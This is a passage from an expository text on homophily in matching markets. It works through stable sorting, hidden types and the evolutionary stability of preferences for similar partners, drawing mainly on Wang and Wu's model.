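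Now give each agent a bonus b for a partner of the same type. An A agent can get 5 + b with another A agent, and a B agent can get 1 + b with another B agent. A mixed pair still has only 8 to divide, so it can't satisfy both partners if 6 + 2b is greater than 8, which means that b is greater than 1. In general, the types separate if

S(AA)/2 + b + S(BB)/2 + b > S(AB)

Multiplying by two and rearranging gives

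4b > 2·S(AB) − S(AA) − S(BB)

In the example, the right-hand side is 16 − 10 − 2 = 4, which again gives a threshold of 1. The factor is 4 because replacing two mixed pairs with one pair of each type gives all four people the bonus. If only the A agents care about similarity, only two people receive it and the threshold doubles to 2.

If the right-hand side is negative, the types separate without any bonus. This is the two-type case of Becker's result that like pairs with like when the surplus is supermodular, meaning that similar partners complement each other in production. A bonus of b has the same effect on sorting as an extra 2b of output from each same-type pair, so an observer who sees only the pairings can't tell whether people like similar partners or are more productive with them.

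Payments can also prevent sorting. If partners have to split everything equally, each partner in a mixed pair gets 4, and the A agents leave to pair with each other because they then get 5, even without a bonus. If payments are possible, the B agents can persuade them to stay by accepting a smaller share. *Random Matching Markets with Correlated Preferences* (2026) gives a different explanation of sorting without payments, which is that people largely agree on who is desirable, as did the four workers who all wanted the most skilled partner.

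Real relationships probably lie between these extremes. Salanié (2024) calls perfectly transferable utility "a very demanding assumption" in *Matching with Transfers*. Partners can divide the profits of a business more easily than the pleasure of living together.

### Can an outsider pay a strongly homophilous agent?

The answer depends on whether the payment, m, goes inside or outside the same-type indicator. If it goes inside, the formula is

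u = (v + m) · 1{same type}

An agent with this preference gets 0 from an outsider however much the outsider pays, so no offer is high enough. Transferable utility also fails in mixed pairs, because a euro the outsider gives up is worth nothing to the agent who receives it. The sorting condition above therefore doesn't apply.

If the payment goes outside, the formula is

u = v · 1{same type} + m

The agent still gets nothing from the interaction, but can enjoy the money. Suppose that A agents have this preference and B agents have no homophily. Each A agent gets 5 from pairing with another A agent, and each B agent gets 1 from pairing with another B agent. A B agent must then pay an A agent more than 5 to form a mixed pair. If the B agent gets 4 from the mixed pair before paying, they can pay at most 3 without ending up worse off than with another B agent, so the two won't pair. If the B agent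 gets 7 instead, they can pay up to 6, and the two could agree on a payment of 5.50.

If both types are strongly homophilous, payments make no difference even outside the indicator. Neither partner gets anything from the interaction, so neither would pay the other enough to make up for losing a similar partner.

Which formula is more natural depends on what v stands for. If v is the pleasure of someone's company, it makes sense to count money separately from v, because a person who gets nothing from an outsider's company can still spend the outsider's money elsewhere. If v is itself money, as with Ana's projects, this is harder to justify, because Ana would refuse to earn any amount by working with Carl but would accept the same amount from him as a side payment. Researchers who try to measure how much money or education makes up for a spouse's different background assume that some amount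 would be enough, which rules out the first formula.

### What if similarity is a matter of degree?

So far, partners have been either similar or not. But people can also be more or less similar in age, income or political views, and when they prefer the most similar partner available, the results can be surprising.

Suppose two men stand at 0 and 1 on a political scale, two women stand at 2 and 3, and everyone wants a spouse of the other sex who is as close as possible. The man at 1 and the woman at 2 are each other's first choice, so they marry, which leaves the man at 0 with the woman at 3. This stable outcome is negative sorting, in which the leftmost man marries the rightmost woman, although everybody wants someone similar. Positive sorting would pair the man at 0 with the woman at 2 and the man at 1 with the woman at 3. It is unstable because both couples would be 2 apart, while the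 man at 1 and the woman at 2 are only 1 apart and would rather have each other.

In *Matching and Sorting when Like Attracts Like*, Clark found that such markets without payments always have exactly one stable matching, but that its pattern depends heavily on how types are distributed among men and women. An earlier version, *Matching and Sorting with Horizontal Heterogeneity*, reports that negative sorting becomes more likely as the two sides become more different.

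The stable matching can also be very unequal. In an example from *Stable Matching as Transport* (2024), types range from −1 to 0 on one side of the market and from 0 to 1 on the other. Positive sorting would put every couple at a distance of 1. The stable matching pairs each −z with z, so the couple at the centre have identical types while the couple at the extremes are 2 apart. The average distance is 1 under both matchings.

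When partners can make payments to each other, who pairs with whom depends on how output falls as partners become less similar. In *"You're Just My Type!" Matching and Payoffs When Like Attracts Like*, Clark (2020) finds full positive sorting if output is a concave function of the difference between partners, so that each further step apart reduces output by more than the last. For example, if output at distance d is 10 − d², the four people above produce 6 + 6 = 12 under positive sorting and 9 + 1 = 10 under negative sorting. Clark also finds positive sorting whenever the two sides have the same distribution of types, since everyone can then have an exact match.

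If the first step apart reduces output the most, output is convex in distance and the result can reverse. With an output of 12 / (1 + d), positive sorting yields 4 + 4 = 8 and negative sorting yields 6 + 3 = 9. Clark finds pure negative sorting in the convex case only if the two distributions don't overlap. Otherwise, as many people as possible marry someone of exactly their own type, and the rest sort negatively. For example, if the men are at 0 and 1 and the women are at 1 and 2, the two people at 1 marry and produce 12, and the other two, who are 2 apart, produce 4. The total is 16, compared with 6 + 6 = 12 under positive sorting.

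A fixed bonus for an exact match is an extreme version of the convex case, because partners lose the whole bonus as soon as their types differ and lose nothing more as the difference grows. If all couples are otherwise equally productive, the bonus creates as many exact matches as possible but does not determine how the remaining people pair up.

In *Composite Sorting*, Boerma, Tsyvinski and colleagues (2023) find a similar mixture in a model of workers and jobs. They assume that the cost of a gap between a worker's skill and the job's requirements rises more slowly as the gap grows, for instance because firms find ways to limit the damage. Workers with the same skill can then be part of both positive and negative sorting.

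Clark's model also shows that being similar to many potential partners doesn't guarantee a high payoff. When partners can pay each other, payoffs tend to rise and fall in waves along the scale, with men's rising where women's fall. This happens because, if a man's wife is to his right, a man slightly further right would produce more with her, while a woman slightly further right would produce less with him. Someone close to the average type on the other side may therefore receive a low payoff, and may even remain single if that is an option.

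### Small populations

Perfect sorting can fail in a small population because a group has an odd number of members. If there are three efficient northerners with a bonus and one southerner, two northerners pair up and the third has to pair with the southerner. The third would rather pair with a northerner, but neither of the other two would gain by switching. In a continuum of people, one such mixed pair makes no difference.

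A small population may also have no stable matching, as in the earlier example where Ana, Bea and Carl all ranked Dan last. If all four were from the same town, a bonus for same-town partners wouldn't help, because it would make every partner more attractive by the same amount. Gale and Shapley showed that a stable matching always exists when people on one side pair only with people on the other, such as men with women.

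If agents can pay each other, homophily can itself prevent stability. Take three A agents and one B agent from the earlier example, each with a bonus of 4, and suppose that everyone would rather stay alone than get less than zero. Two A agents together are worth 10 + 8 = 18, or 9 each if they split it equally. The third can get at most 8, even if the B agent hands over everything their pair produces. So the third can offer one of the others 9.40 and keep 8.60, which makes both better off. The A agent who lost a partner can then make a similar offer, and no division of the 18 stops this. With a bonus of 3 or less, the B agent can pay the third A agent as much as the other two get, and the matching is stable.

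## What changes when types are hidden?

In the examples above, efficient northerners with a tiny bonus separate from southerners because they can see who else is a northerner. When types are hidden, the person they leave with might turn out to be another southerner. Efficient northerners may therefore stay with southerners they would like to leave, even if their bonus is large, while strongly homophilous northerners leave anyway.

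### Labels

Suppose a quarter of the population are northerners, and nobody can see where anyone else is from. All the northerners have a northern accent, and an equal number of southerners have picked it up. Someone with the accent then has a 50% chance of being a northerner, and someone without it cannot be a northerner.

In the model of Wang and Wu, the accent is a label, a public sign that carries information about people's types but has no direct effect on anyone's utility. A northerner gets the bonus only if the partner is a northerner, whatever the partner's accent. For each label, q is the probability that a person with that label is a northerner. These probabilities, weighted by the share of people with each label, must average out to the true share of northerners, as they do here: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. Visible types are the special case in which q is 1 for one label and 0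 for the other.

Labels also include whatever people can learn from watching each other. If northerners with the accent behaved differently from southerners with the accent, observers could tell them apart, so they would have different labels. The labels are therefore part of the outcome, along with the pairs and their actions. Wang and Wu make no assumption about how much people know at the start, and their results still hold if some people's types are already public, as long as others stay hidden.

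### When can two people leave together?

When types are hidden, a person's eagerness to leave their current match for a new partner can reveal something about their type. Liu, Mailath and colleagues (2014), in *Stable Matching With Incomplete Information*, described this as the key conceptual problem for markets in which only one side has hidden types, because the definition of a blocking pair has to allow for what the uninformed person might infer. *Incomplete Information and Matching of Likes* (2025) uses a definition it calls naive and finds that many matchings that reveal very little about hidden types are stable.

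Economists have proposed several other definitions. According to *Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc* (2025), a 2020 paper by Qingmin Liu specifies what people believe both in the proposed matching and after a deviation from it. In *Learning by matching*, Yi-Chun Chen and Gaoji Hu require that nobody can learn anything more from the fact that no one is switching partners. Wang and Wu build on these papers and on a 2023 theory by Chen and Hu. Liu calls the field "nascent" in *Matching with Incomplete Information* (2023).

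Wang and Wu's own definition is cautious. Two people who want to leave their partners for each other make a proposal, which specifies a type for each of them (the targeted type) and what each will do. They form a blocking pair only if two conditions hold for both of them:

1. Keeping to the proposal is the best thing they can do.
2. It makes them strictly better off than they are now.

Each person can rely on a partner of the targeted type to join and follow the proposal, but someone of the other type with the same label might join instead. The two conditions must hold whether or not such people join, and however badly they behave.

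Wang and Wu illustrate this with the work-or-shirk game in which a pair's total is 8 if both work, 6 if both shirk and 5 if only one works. Half of the people are efficient northerners without a bonus and half are selfish southerners. Everyone has the same label and everyone shirks. Two northerners now propose to leave and work together. The worst that a southerner can do to them is to join and shirk, in which case working has an expected utility of

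0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5

This is more than the 6 that a northerner has now, and more than the 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5 she would get by breaking her promise and shirking. So the northerners leave, even though they can't recognise each other and have no homophily. If q is the share of northerners, leaving is better than staying when 8q + 5(1 − q) > 6, that is, when q is above one third.

A bonus doesn't lower this threshold. The current partner and the new one have the same label, so they are equally likely to be northerners. A bonus therefore adds qb to the value of both and cancels out. If only a quarter of people are northerners, everyone could go on shirking even if the northerners had a bonus of 1,000. In an online appendix, Wang and Wu prove that a minority of efficient agents can get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium, whatever their bonus, in any game that has one from which either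 partner would strictly lose by deviating alone.

Strong homophily does solve the problem. To a strongly homophilous northerner, a current partner who shirks is worth 6q and a new partner is worth at least 8q, which is more whenever q is positive.

### A bonus that is too small

A bonus should help more if leaving improves the chance of finding a similar partner. Leaving does improve that chance in Wang and Wu's main example, but this may still not be enough.

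Two partners each choose whether to lead or follow. If one leads and the other follows, the leader earns 3 and the follower 1. Otherwise, both earn nothing. The northerners are efficient and have a bonus of b. The southerners are selfish among themselves, but always want to lead when their partner is a northerner.

Take the population with the accents, and suppose that everyone who has the accent follows a partner who doesn't. A northerner then knows that her partner is a southerner, so her match is worth 4 to her, the total payoff. With another northerner she could have 4 + b. But if she leaves with someone who has the accent and tries to lead, that person might be a southerner who also leads, and then she gets nothing. Her expected utility from leaving is

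q × (4 + b) + (1 − q) × 0

so leaving pays only if q(4 + b) is greater than 4. With a bonus of 4 and a q of 0.5, it is exactly 4, and she stays.

The northerner who would follow risks less, because she still gets a total of 4 with a southerner who leads. But one of the two has to lead, and a blocking pair requires both partners to be willing.

No other pair can block this outcome either. A northerner can't get more than 4 from any southerner. If two southerners left together, one would have to follow and earn 1, and everyone already earns at least 1. If both chose at random instead, each would expect only 0.75. Two northerners can't choose at random, because each would rather follow for certain if a southerner who always leads might join.

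The northerners lose a lot of material payoff in this outcome. They are 25% of the population and earn 1 each. Of the southerners, who make up 75%, two thirds lead and earn 3, while one third follow and earn 1, so their average is

(2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 1 ≈ 2.33

If northerners paired only with each other, half would lead and half would follow, and their average payoff would be 2. Every mixed pair reaches the highest total payoff, but southerners have the better role more often.

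### Would she keep her promise?

Even if leaving pays, the northerner who has promised to lead must also want to keep her promise. If she follows instead, she gets only the bonus from a northerner, who is following too, and 4 from a southerner who leads. Leading is therefore at least as good as following if

q(4 + b) ≥ qb + 4(1 − q)

The bonus cancels out again, which leaves q ≥ 0.5.

| Northerner's preference | Leaving pays if | She would lead as promised if | She leaves if |
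|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, b = 1 | q > 0.8 | q ≥ 0.5 | q > 0.8 |
| Weak, b = 4 | q > 0.5 | q ≥ 0.5 | q > 0.5 |
| Weak, b = 16 | q > 0.2 | q ≥ 0.5 | q ≥ 0.5 |
| Strong | q > 0 | q > 0 | q > 0 |

For example, suppose the bonus is 16 and q is 0.3. A northerner who leaves and leads expects 0.3 × 20 = 6, which is more than her current 4. But she would expect 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 4 = 7.6 if she followed, so her promise to lead isn't credible.

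The August 2026 version of the model allows a coin toss, but this doesn't remove the obstacle. If the toss comes out in favor of leading, she faces the same choice as before.

### Why strongly homophilous agents leave

A strongly homophilous northerner gets 0 from her current partner, because she knows that he is a southerner. Leaving with someone who has the accent gives her 4 if that person is a northerner and 0 otherwise, so her expected utility is 4q, or 2 when q is 0.5. Even if only one in a hundred people with the accent were a northerner, her expected utility would be 0.04, and she would still leave.

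She also has no reason to break her promise. If she leads as agreed, she gets 4q. If she follows, she gets nothing, since a northern partner would be following too and a southern partner is worth nothing to her. A southerner who joins can reduce her chance of finding a northerner, but can't change what she should do or make her worse off than she is now.

A cross-type discount works almost as well. With a discount of γ, a northerner's current match is worth 4γ and leaving to lead is worth 4q, where q is the northerners' share of the people with the accent. Northerners do better by leaving if q is greater than γ, and they would then also keep their promise. If γ is 0.01, they leave when their share is above 1%.

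In the August 2026 version, Wang and Wu show that people with no homophily can also get stuck if they value their own payoff only when the pair reaches the highest possible total. In their example, a leader earns 4 and a follower earns 2, and these people are currently following southerners. Two of them could leave and toss a coin for the better role, which would give each an expected payoff of 3. But a southerner who joined would always lead, so a person who left would follow half of the time and get 2, and lead half of the time and get 0, for an average of 1. If q is the probability that the new partner is of their own type, leaving is worth 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q, which is less than their current 2 when q is below 0.5. They have the same problem as the weakly homophilous northerners, because their utility depends on how an outsider behaves.

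Strong homophily doesn't guarantee perfect sorting by type, however. Wang and Wu prove that if the northerners are efficient and strongly homophilous, then in any stable outcome people pair only with others who have the same label, and pairs that might include a northerner play efficiently. But people with the same label can be of different types. Suppose half of the people with the accent are northerners, the southerners are efficient too, and people with the accent pair with each other and play efficiently. A northerner then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 = 2. She can't be sure of more than 2 with any other partner who has the accent, so she stays, and half of the northerners have southern partners without knowing it.

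### Is a large enough bonus always enough?

If leaving only had to pay, there would be a large enough bonus for any given q. Solving q(4 + b) > 4 for b gives

b > 4(1 − q)/q

The bonus would have to be above 4 if q is 0.5, above 16 if q is 0.2 and above 36 if q is 0.1. Whatever the bonus, northerners stay if q is low enough. No single bonus therefore suits every population, although one can choose a bonus to suit a known population.

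Even a bonus chosen to suit the population may fail when northerners must also want to keep their promises. In the example, no bonus is large enough if q is below 0.5.

Northerners can get stuck even if they are a large majority. Wang and Wu prove that, in the lead-or-follow game and others like it, for every bonus and every share of northerners, there is a stable outcome in which some northerners stay with southerners and have the worse role. The southerners in the proof are slightly different, because among themselves they want only to reach the highest total. Suppose that 900 out of every 1,000 people are northerners, with a bonus of 4:

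| Group | Northerners | Southerners | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly northern | 880 | 0 | Pair with each other |
| Could be either | 20 | 40 | Follow clearly southern partners |
| Clearly southern | 0 | 60 | Lead partners who could be either |

The 20 northerners in the middle group want to join the 880, but the 880 already have northern partners and would gain nothing. The 20 also cannot find each other, because only a third of their group are northerners. For larger bonuses, the proof makes northerners rarer in the middle group. With a bonus of 16, a share of at most one in eight is enough.

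Perfect sorting, with everyone's type public, is also stable in all these populations. Liu and colleagues similarly find that hiding types in their model never removes a stable outcome and may add new ones. So when types are hidden, weak homophily still allows sorting but no longer guarantees it.

### How much depends on the cautious definition?

The result for strong homophily doesn't depend on the definition being so demanding, since northerners who leave under it would also leave under a more lenient one. Wang and Wu give this as one reason for choosing it. But a demanding definition also makes it easier to show that weakly homophilous agents get stuck, so that result needs a separate defence.

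They argue that the northerners' fear is reasonable because a southerner with the accent has a rational motive to join a northerner. He currently follows and gets 1, but if he joined a northerner and led, he would get 4.

This is convincing if the southerner knows that his new partner is a northerner, but he can't see types either. If other southerners might also pose as northerners, he gets 4 with probability q and otherwise ends up with a southerner who also leads, so he expects 4q. When q is 0.5, he expects 2 and joins, so the fear is justified in the worked example with a bonus of 4. When q is 0.25 or less, he expects at most 1 from leading and less than 1 from following, so he has no reason to join. A northerner who worked this out would conclude that anyone willing to follow her must be a northerner, and even a tiny bonus would make her leave. The result therefore depends on the definition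 when q is this low.

It also does so when the bonus is large. With a bonus of 16 and q = 0.3, suppose two people with the accent agree that each will follow if northern and lead if southern. Northerners then expect 7.6 instead of 4, and southerners expect 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 instead of 1. Everyone gains, and nobody would want to break the agreement. Wang and Wu's definition excludes this agreement because it must also work if no southerners join. In that case, each northerner would expect the other to follow and would therefore prefer to lead.

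Wang and Wu's other reason for being cautious is that the alternative is hard to define. If southerners respond rationally, their behaviour may reveal who they are, which may change what their partners want to do. A definition would have to specify how people anticipate all this. In an example in the online appendix, strongly homophilous northerners would gain by leaving whatever the southerners did. If no southerners join them, each southerner would gain by joining. If southerners join on both sides, they often meet each other and would have done better to stay where they were. If they join on only one side, those on the other side want to join as well. A definition that required a consistent prediction of who joins would therefore keep the northerners where they are.

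*Information-Credible Stability in Matching with Incomplete Information* (Mishra, 2025) instead lets two people who are considering a deviation use credible but costly tests first, which rules out what Mishra calls "fear-driven matchings". Suppose a northerner with a bonus of 4 could test someone with the accent before leaving her current partner. With a q of 0.5, a perfect test would be worth 2 to her, because half of the time it would let her exchange a match worth 4 for one worth 8. If tests are perfect and free, Mishra's definition gives the same stable outcomes as visible types, but if they are uninformative, the fear remains.

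## Which of the two preferences could evolution favour?

A bonus for similar partners has no material value. The pleasure a northerner takes in the company of other northerners doesn't raise anyone's income or number of children. Evolution can therefore favour homophily only if it leads people to partners or behaviour that bring higher material payoffs. In the model of Wang and Wu, both forms of homophily can do this when types are visible, as long as people also value their pair's total payoff. When types are hidden, strong homophily still protects these people against every rival, but weak homophily may not.

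### From preferences to payoffs and back

The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992. In such models, people choose their actions (and in Wang and Wu's model also their partners) according to their preferences, and these choices earn them material payoffs. Preferences whose holders earn more become more common, because children inherit them or other people copy them. Wang and Wu assume that people settle into a stable outcome long before the shares of the types change noticeably.

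Suppose some people in the work-or-shirk game like working. Such a person is content when paired with a shirker but earns 0, while the shirker earns 4. The taste for work will die out if people who have it mostly meet shirkers, but it will spread if they mostly meet each other, since two workers earn 3 each and two shirkers earn only 1 each.

The March 2025 version of the model compares two types at a time, here northerners and southerners, by their average material payoffs. It uses three definitions:

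- The northerners' preference is neutrally stable if northerners earn at least as much as southerners in every stable outcome, whatever the southerners' preference and whatever share of the population they make up.
- It is evolutionarily stable against a particular southern preference if northerners never earn less than those southerners and, at every population share, earn strictly more in at least one stable outcome.
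- It is evolutionarily unstable if some other preference is evolutionarily stable against it.

The comparison has to hold at every population share, so a neutrally stable preference can resist a few invaders and can also keep up with rivals when few people have it. Ties are allowed because southerners who keep to themselves and behave exactly like northerners will always earn the same. "Unstable" here means only that some rival never does worse and sometimes does better.

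### Why both forms succeed when types are visible

The table gives the March 2025 results. As before, efficient agents value the pair's total payoff and selfish agents value their own. An outcome is efficient if it has the highest possible total payoff, and unequal if one partner earns more than the other.

| Northerners' preference | Types visible | Types hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient, any bonus | Neutrally stable in every game | Unstable if every efficient outcome is unequal |
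| Efficient, strong homophily | Neutrally stable in every game | Neutrally stable in every game |
| Selfish, large bonus | Neutrally stable if all loser-best equilibria are efficient | No general result |
| Selfish, strong homophily | Neutrally stable if all loser-best equilibria are efficient | Neutrally stable if all Nash equilibria are efficient |

The proof for efficient northerners builds on the sorting result that they pair only with each other and always reach the highest total, M. Their average payoff is therefore M/2, even if one partner gets more than the other. The southerners must also pair with each other, so their average can't exceed M/2. If the southerners can settle on an equilibrium with a lower total, the northerners are evolutionarily stable against them.

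Without homophily, southerners would gain some of what northerners lose. Suppose the highest total in a game is 10, split into 2 and 8, and the northerners are efficient but have no bonus. A fifth of the population are southerners who insist on the better role with northerners, and half of them have northern partners. The southerners average 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. One in eight northerners has a southern partner, so the northerners average 7/8 × 5 + 1/8 × 2 ≈ 4.6.

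Wang and Wu show that this weakness is general. If every efficient outcome is unequal, any preference that ignores the partner's type is unstable, including selfishness, altruism and spite. The rival in their proof plays efficiently with its own kind, and with everyone else it wants an efficient outcome in which it earns at least as much as its partner. Even a tiny bonus keeps such rivals away from efficient northerners.

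Homophily helps selfish people much less. In the earlier three-action game, selfish northerners who separate from everyone else play B with each other and earn 3 each, while efficient southerners average 5. A bonus can also be too small to separate them. In the game where southerners always play B with northerners, a selfish northerner with a bonus of 1 or less stays with a southerner and earns 3, while the southerner earns 5.

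A selfish agent's bonus can be arbitrarily small in one case, when the game has an efficient Nash equilibrium in which both partners do the same thing and so earn M/2 each. A selfish northerner who could get M/2 with another northerner will stay with a southerner only for more than M/2. The southerner then gets less than M/2, so any remaining mixed pairs help the northerners.

### Why only the strong form is safe when types are hidden

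To prove that weak homophily fails, Wang and Wu construct southerners who want the highest total when matched with each other but always want the better role when matched with anyone else. They show that these southerners never earn less than efficient northerners with a bonus, and sometimes earn more.

The southerners never earn less because they can always pair with each other. Suppose people with one label pair with people who have another. If the label with the larger share of southerners had the worse role, two southerners with that label would leave their partners and pair with each other. So whenever roles are unequal, the label with the larger share of southerners has the better role, and southerners earn at least M/2 on average.

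The southerners earn strictly more than the northerners when some northerners are stuck in the worse role. In the earlier lead-or-follow population of 900 northerners and 100 southerners, 20 northerners follow southerners and cannot find each other. The northerners earn an average of (880 × 2 + 20 × 1) / 900 ≈ 1.98, and the southerners earn an average of (60 × 3 + 40 × 1) / 100 = 2.2.

Weak homophily can survive despite this vulnerability, because perfect sorting is also stable in the same population and gives both types an average of 2. The model doesn't establish which of the two outcomes is more likely.

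Strongly homophilous northerners value the pair's total payoff only when their partner shares their label, and they always play efficiently if that partner might be a northerner. Some partners with the same label may be southerners. These southerners can't take the better role more often than northerners do, because their role would then identify them as southerners and they would have a different label. The northerners therefore average exactly M/2. Any southerners whose label identifies them are matched only with each other and average at most M/2.

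If weakly and strongly homophilous people compete directly and both are efficient, they tie, by the same proof. Everyone pairs within their own label, and pairs that might include a strongly homophilous person play efficiently. Weakly homophilous people whose label reveals their type can recognise each other, so they play efficiently too. Both types then average M/2. Strong homophily has an advantage over weak homophily only if there are other people around who exploit the weak form. The abstract of the March version calls strong homophily "necessary" under hidden types, but the propositions show only that it is sufficient when combined with efficiency, and that some alternatives fail.

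Strong homophily can even hurt selfish people. In one of Wang and Wu's games, partners earn something only if exactly one of them plays A. The A player earns 8 if the other plays B and 7 if the other plays C, and the other player earns 10 in both cases. A with B is efficient, with total earnings of 18, and is also the loser-best equilibrium. Suppose that northerners are selfish and strongly homophilous, and that out of every 18 people, 5 are clearly northern, 8 are clearly southern, and 5 could be either (4 are in fact northern and 1 is southern).

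The clearly northern people play C with those who could be either, who play A. The C players earn 10, but they value it only if their partner is a northerner, so their expected utility is 10 × 4/5 = 8. If two C players paired up to play A and B, the one playing A would still get 8 and so would have no reason to move. The A players earn 7 from partners they know to be northerners. If two of them paired up, the one playing A would expect at most 8 × 4/5 = 6.4. Everyone therefore stays, and each of these pairs produces 17 instead of the 18 it would produce by playing A and B. The northerners average (5 × 10 + 4 × 7) / 9 ≈ 8.67, while the southerners, most of whom play A and B with each other, average about 8.78.

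### What changed in August 2026

In the August 2026 version, Wang and Wu use correlated equilibrium, so partners can toss a coin for their roles if both are willing to abide by the result. They also replace "neutrally stable" with "evolutionarily dominant", and "unstable" with "evolutionarily dominated". The conditions are the same apart from the coin toss, so a dominant preference may still do no better than tie with its rivals.

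The coin toss makes plain selfishness, without any homophily, dominant in every game where selfish partners have an efficient correlated equilibrium. One such game is the lead-or-follow game, where plain selfishness was unstable in the March version. Two selfish people can now toss for the better role and expect 2 each, which is half of the highest total. The coin doesn't help selfish people in the work-or-shirk game, because each would shirk however it landed.

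The main results leave out the bonus, as mentioned earlier, and cover two classes of preference: strong homophily combined with efficiency, and a concern for one's own payoff on condition of efficient play. Wang and Wu call people with this conditional preference "morally constrained selfish":

u = π · 1{efficient}

Here π is the agent's own material payoff, and the indicator is 1 if the pair's total is as high as possible and 0 otherwise. The partner's type doesn't appear in the formula.

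When types are visible, this preference is dominant in every game. Two people who have it can always find an efficient agreement and toss a coin for the roles, which gives each of them an expected M/2. They will therefore leave any match that gives them less than M/2, so they don't need to avoid outsiders. Since the population can't average more than M/2, no other preference can do better.

This reverses one of the conclusions of the March version. Without a coin toss, a preference that ignored the partner's type was always unstable if every efficient outcome was unequal. If partners can toss a coin, people with such a preference can split the gains fairly and so avoid exploitation. Whether a preference must be homophilous to be stable when types are visible therefore depends on whether partners can take turns or toss coins, which most people presumably can.

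When types are hidden, the morally constrained can get stuck in the worse role, because an outsider may join them and insist on leading. Wang and Wu prove that their preference is dominated whenever a game has only one efficient combination of actions, apart from swapping the roles, and that combination gives the players unequal payoffs. Many familiar games are like this, such as the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but each prefers a different activity. Strong homophily combined with efficiency remains dominant in every game, though Wang and Wu don't claim that no other preference could do as well.

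### Can a preference for different partners survive?

Heterophily can persist too. In an example from Wang and Wu, partners each choose whether to work or shirk. Each earns 4 if both work and 3 if both shirk. If only one works, the worker earns 1 and the shirker 5. Half the population are northerners and half are southerners. Everyone values their own payoff, and their partner's too if the partner is of the other type.

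In a mixed pair, both partners work, earn 4 and have a utility of 8. In a same-type pair, both are selfish, so they shirk and earn 3. Everyone therefore ends up in a mixed pair. A newcomer of a third type can't lure anyone away, because nobody can get more than 8.

An imbalance between the types also corrects itself. With 60 northerners and 40 southerners, 20 northerners have to pair with each other. The northerners then earn an average of (40 × 4 + 20 × 3) / 60 ≈ 3.67 and the southerners earn 4, so the northerners' share falls until the two types are equally common again.

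But this arrangement needs an efficient outcome that treats both sides equally. Wang and Wu prove that if different types pair up in a population that can resist every small invasion, both partners must expect the same payoff. An appendix to the March version gives an example with unequal outcomes, in which two types prefer each other and take turns in roles with payoffs of 5 and 1. A newcomer who always insists on the better role can exploit this by pairing with one of them, who accepts 1 because the total payoff is still as high as possible. A population of several efficient types that each prefer their own kind avoids this problem because newcomers can't find partners among them.

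### Models that put homophily somewhere else

Wang and Wu assume a preference and derive who pairs with whom. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, instead assume a matching rule and ask which preferences survive under it. People in their model can't choose their partners or see each other's preferences. The rule's index of assortativity, σ, is defined for when a new type is very rare. It is the probability that someone of the established type meets another person of that type, minus the probability that someone of the new type meets a person of the established type. The index is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type. When siblings interact, it is 1/2 for a trait they inherit from their parents.

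The preference that succeeds is a mixture of selfishness and Kantian morality. If x is one's own action and y is the partner's, then

u = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

The second term is what a person would earn if their partner acted the same way, and κ is the degree of morality. Alger and Weibull prove that, under some technical conditions, evolution favours a degree of morality equal to the index of assortativity, κ = σ.

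The original work-or-shirk game shows why. Two workers earn 3 each, two shirkers earn 1 each, and a worker paired with a shirker earns 0. If a few workers appear among shirkers, they meet another worker with probability σ and earn 3σ on average, while the shirkers earn about 1, so the workers spread if σ is greater than 1/3. A person with a degree of morality κ who expects a partner to shirk values working at (1 − κ) × 0 + κ × 3 = 3κ and shirking at 1, so they work if κ is greater than 1/3. When κ equals σ, the person does what would be most profitable for a rare newcomer, so no newcomer can gain by acting differently. This predicts that siblings will work, because their σ is above 1/3, and that strangers who meet at random will shirk.

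So mixing with similar people can make people behave more morally, whether or not they want similar partners. But the model doesn't explain where a taste for similar partners comes from, because it takes the sorting as given. Even full Kantian morality can yield less than the efficient outcome. In the lead-or-follow game, where a leader earns 3 and a follower 1, two Kantians each choose the strategy that would be best if both chose it. That strategy is to pick a role at random, which gives each an expected payoff of 1, while efficient pairs take different roles and average 2 each.

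Jonathan Newton's 2017 model lets the degree of assortativity evolve. According to Wang and Wu, Newton found that Kantian preferences can prevail if they come with a rule that their holders pair only with each other. This rule builds strong homophily into the matching process rather than into preferences. It gives the same protection as the strongly homophilic preference in Wang and Wu's model, but it doesn't explain why outsiders are always excluded.

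Jiabin Wu's 2020 model bases homophily on observable labels. It assumes that people pair with others who have the same label and that labels are correlated with hidden preferences. In Wu's later paper with Wang, *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, both the pairing and the correlation follow from people's choices.

A 2026 working paper by Michelle Avataneo compares universalism with particularism, in which people's behaviour can depend on who their partner is. According to Wang and Wu's summary, universalism does better when people are unlikely to meet the same partner again, and particularism does better when they are likely to.

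### An inherited rule for choosing partners

Biologists have also modelled homophily as an inherited rule of behaviour. In *The Evolution of Homophily* (Fu, Nowak and colleagues, 2012), each individual has a visible trait, such as a colour, and a probability p of seeking a partner with the same trait. Otherwise it seeks a partner with a different trait. Individuals meet at random and interact only if each is the kind of partner the other is seeking. Two individuals with the same trait therefore interact with probability p₁ × p₂, and two with different traits with probability (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂). An interaction gives a payoff of a if the traits are the same and b if they differ. Individuals with higher payoffs have more offspring, and both the trait and p occasionally mutate.

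Homophily can evolve here even if different partners are worth more, because one group's homophily reduces what the other can gain by seeking outsiders. Suppose there are 50 blue and 50 red individuals, and the red ones seek their own colour 80% of the time. If the blue ones always sought red partners, only 20% of the red individuals they met would agree. Each blue individual would then get 50 × 0.2 × b = 10b from meeting everyone once, where b is the payoff from a partner of the other colour. If they always sought blue partners, each would get 49a, where a is the payoff from a partner of the same colour. Homophily therefore gives the higher payoff as long as a is greater than about 0.2b.

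Fu and colleagues calculate that, in the long run, the average individual becomes homophilous if a > Kb, where

K = ν(μ + ν + 2)(M − 1) / [ν(μ + ν + 2) + (μ + 2ν + 3)M]

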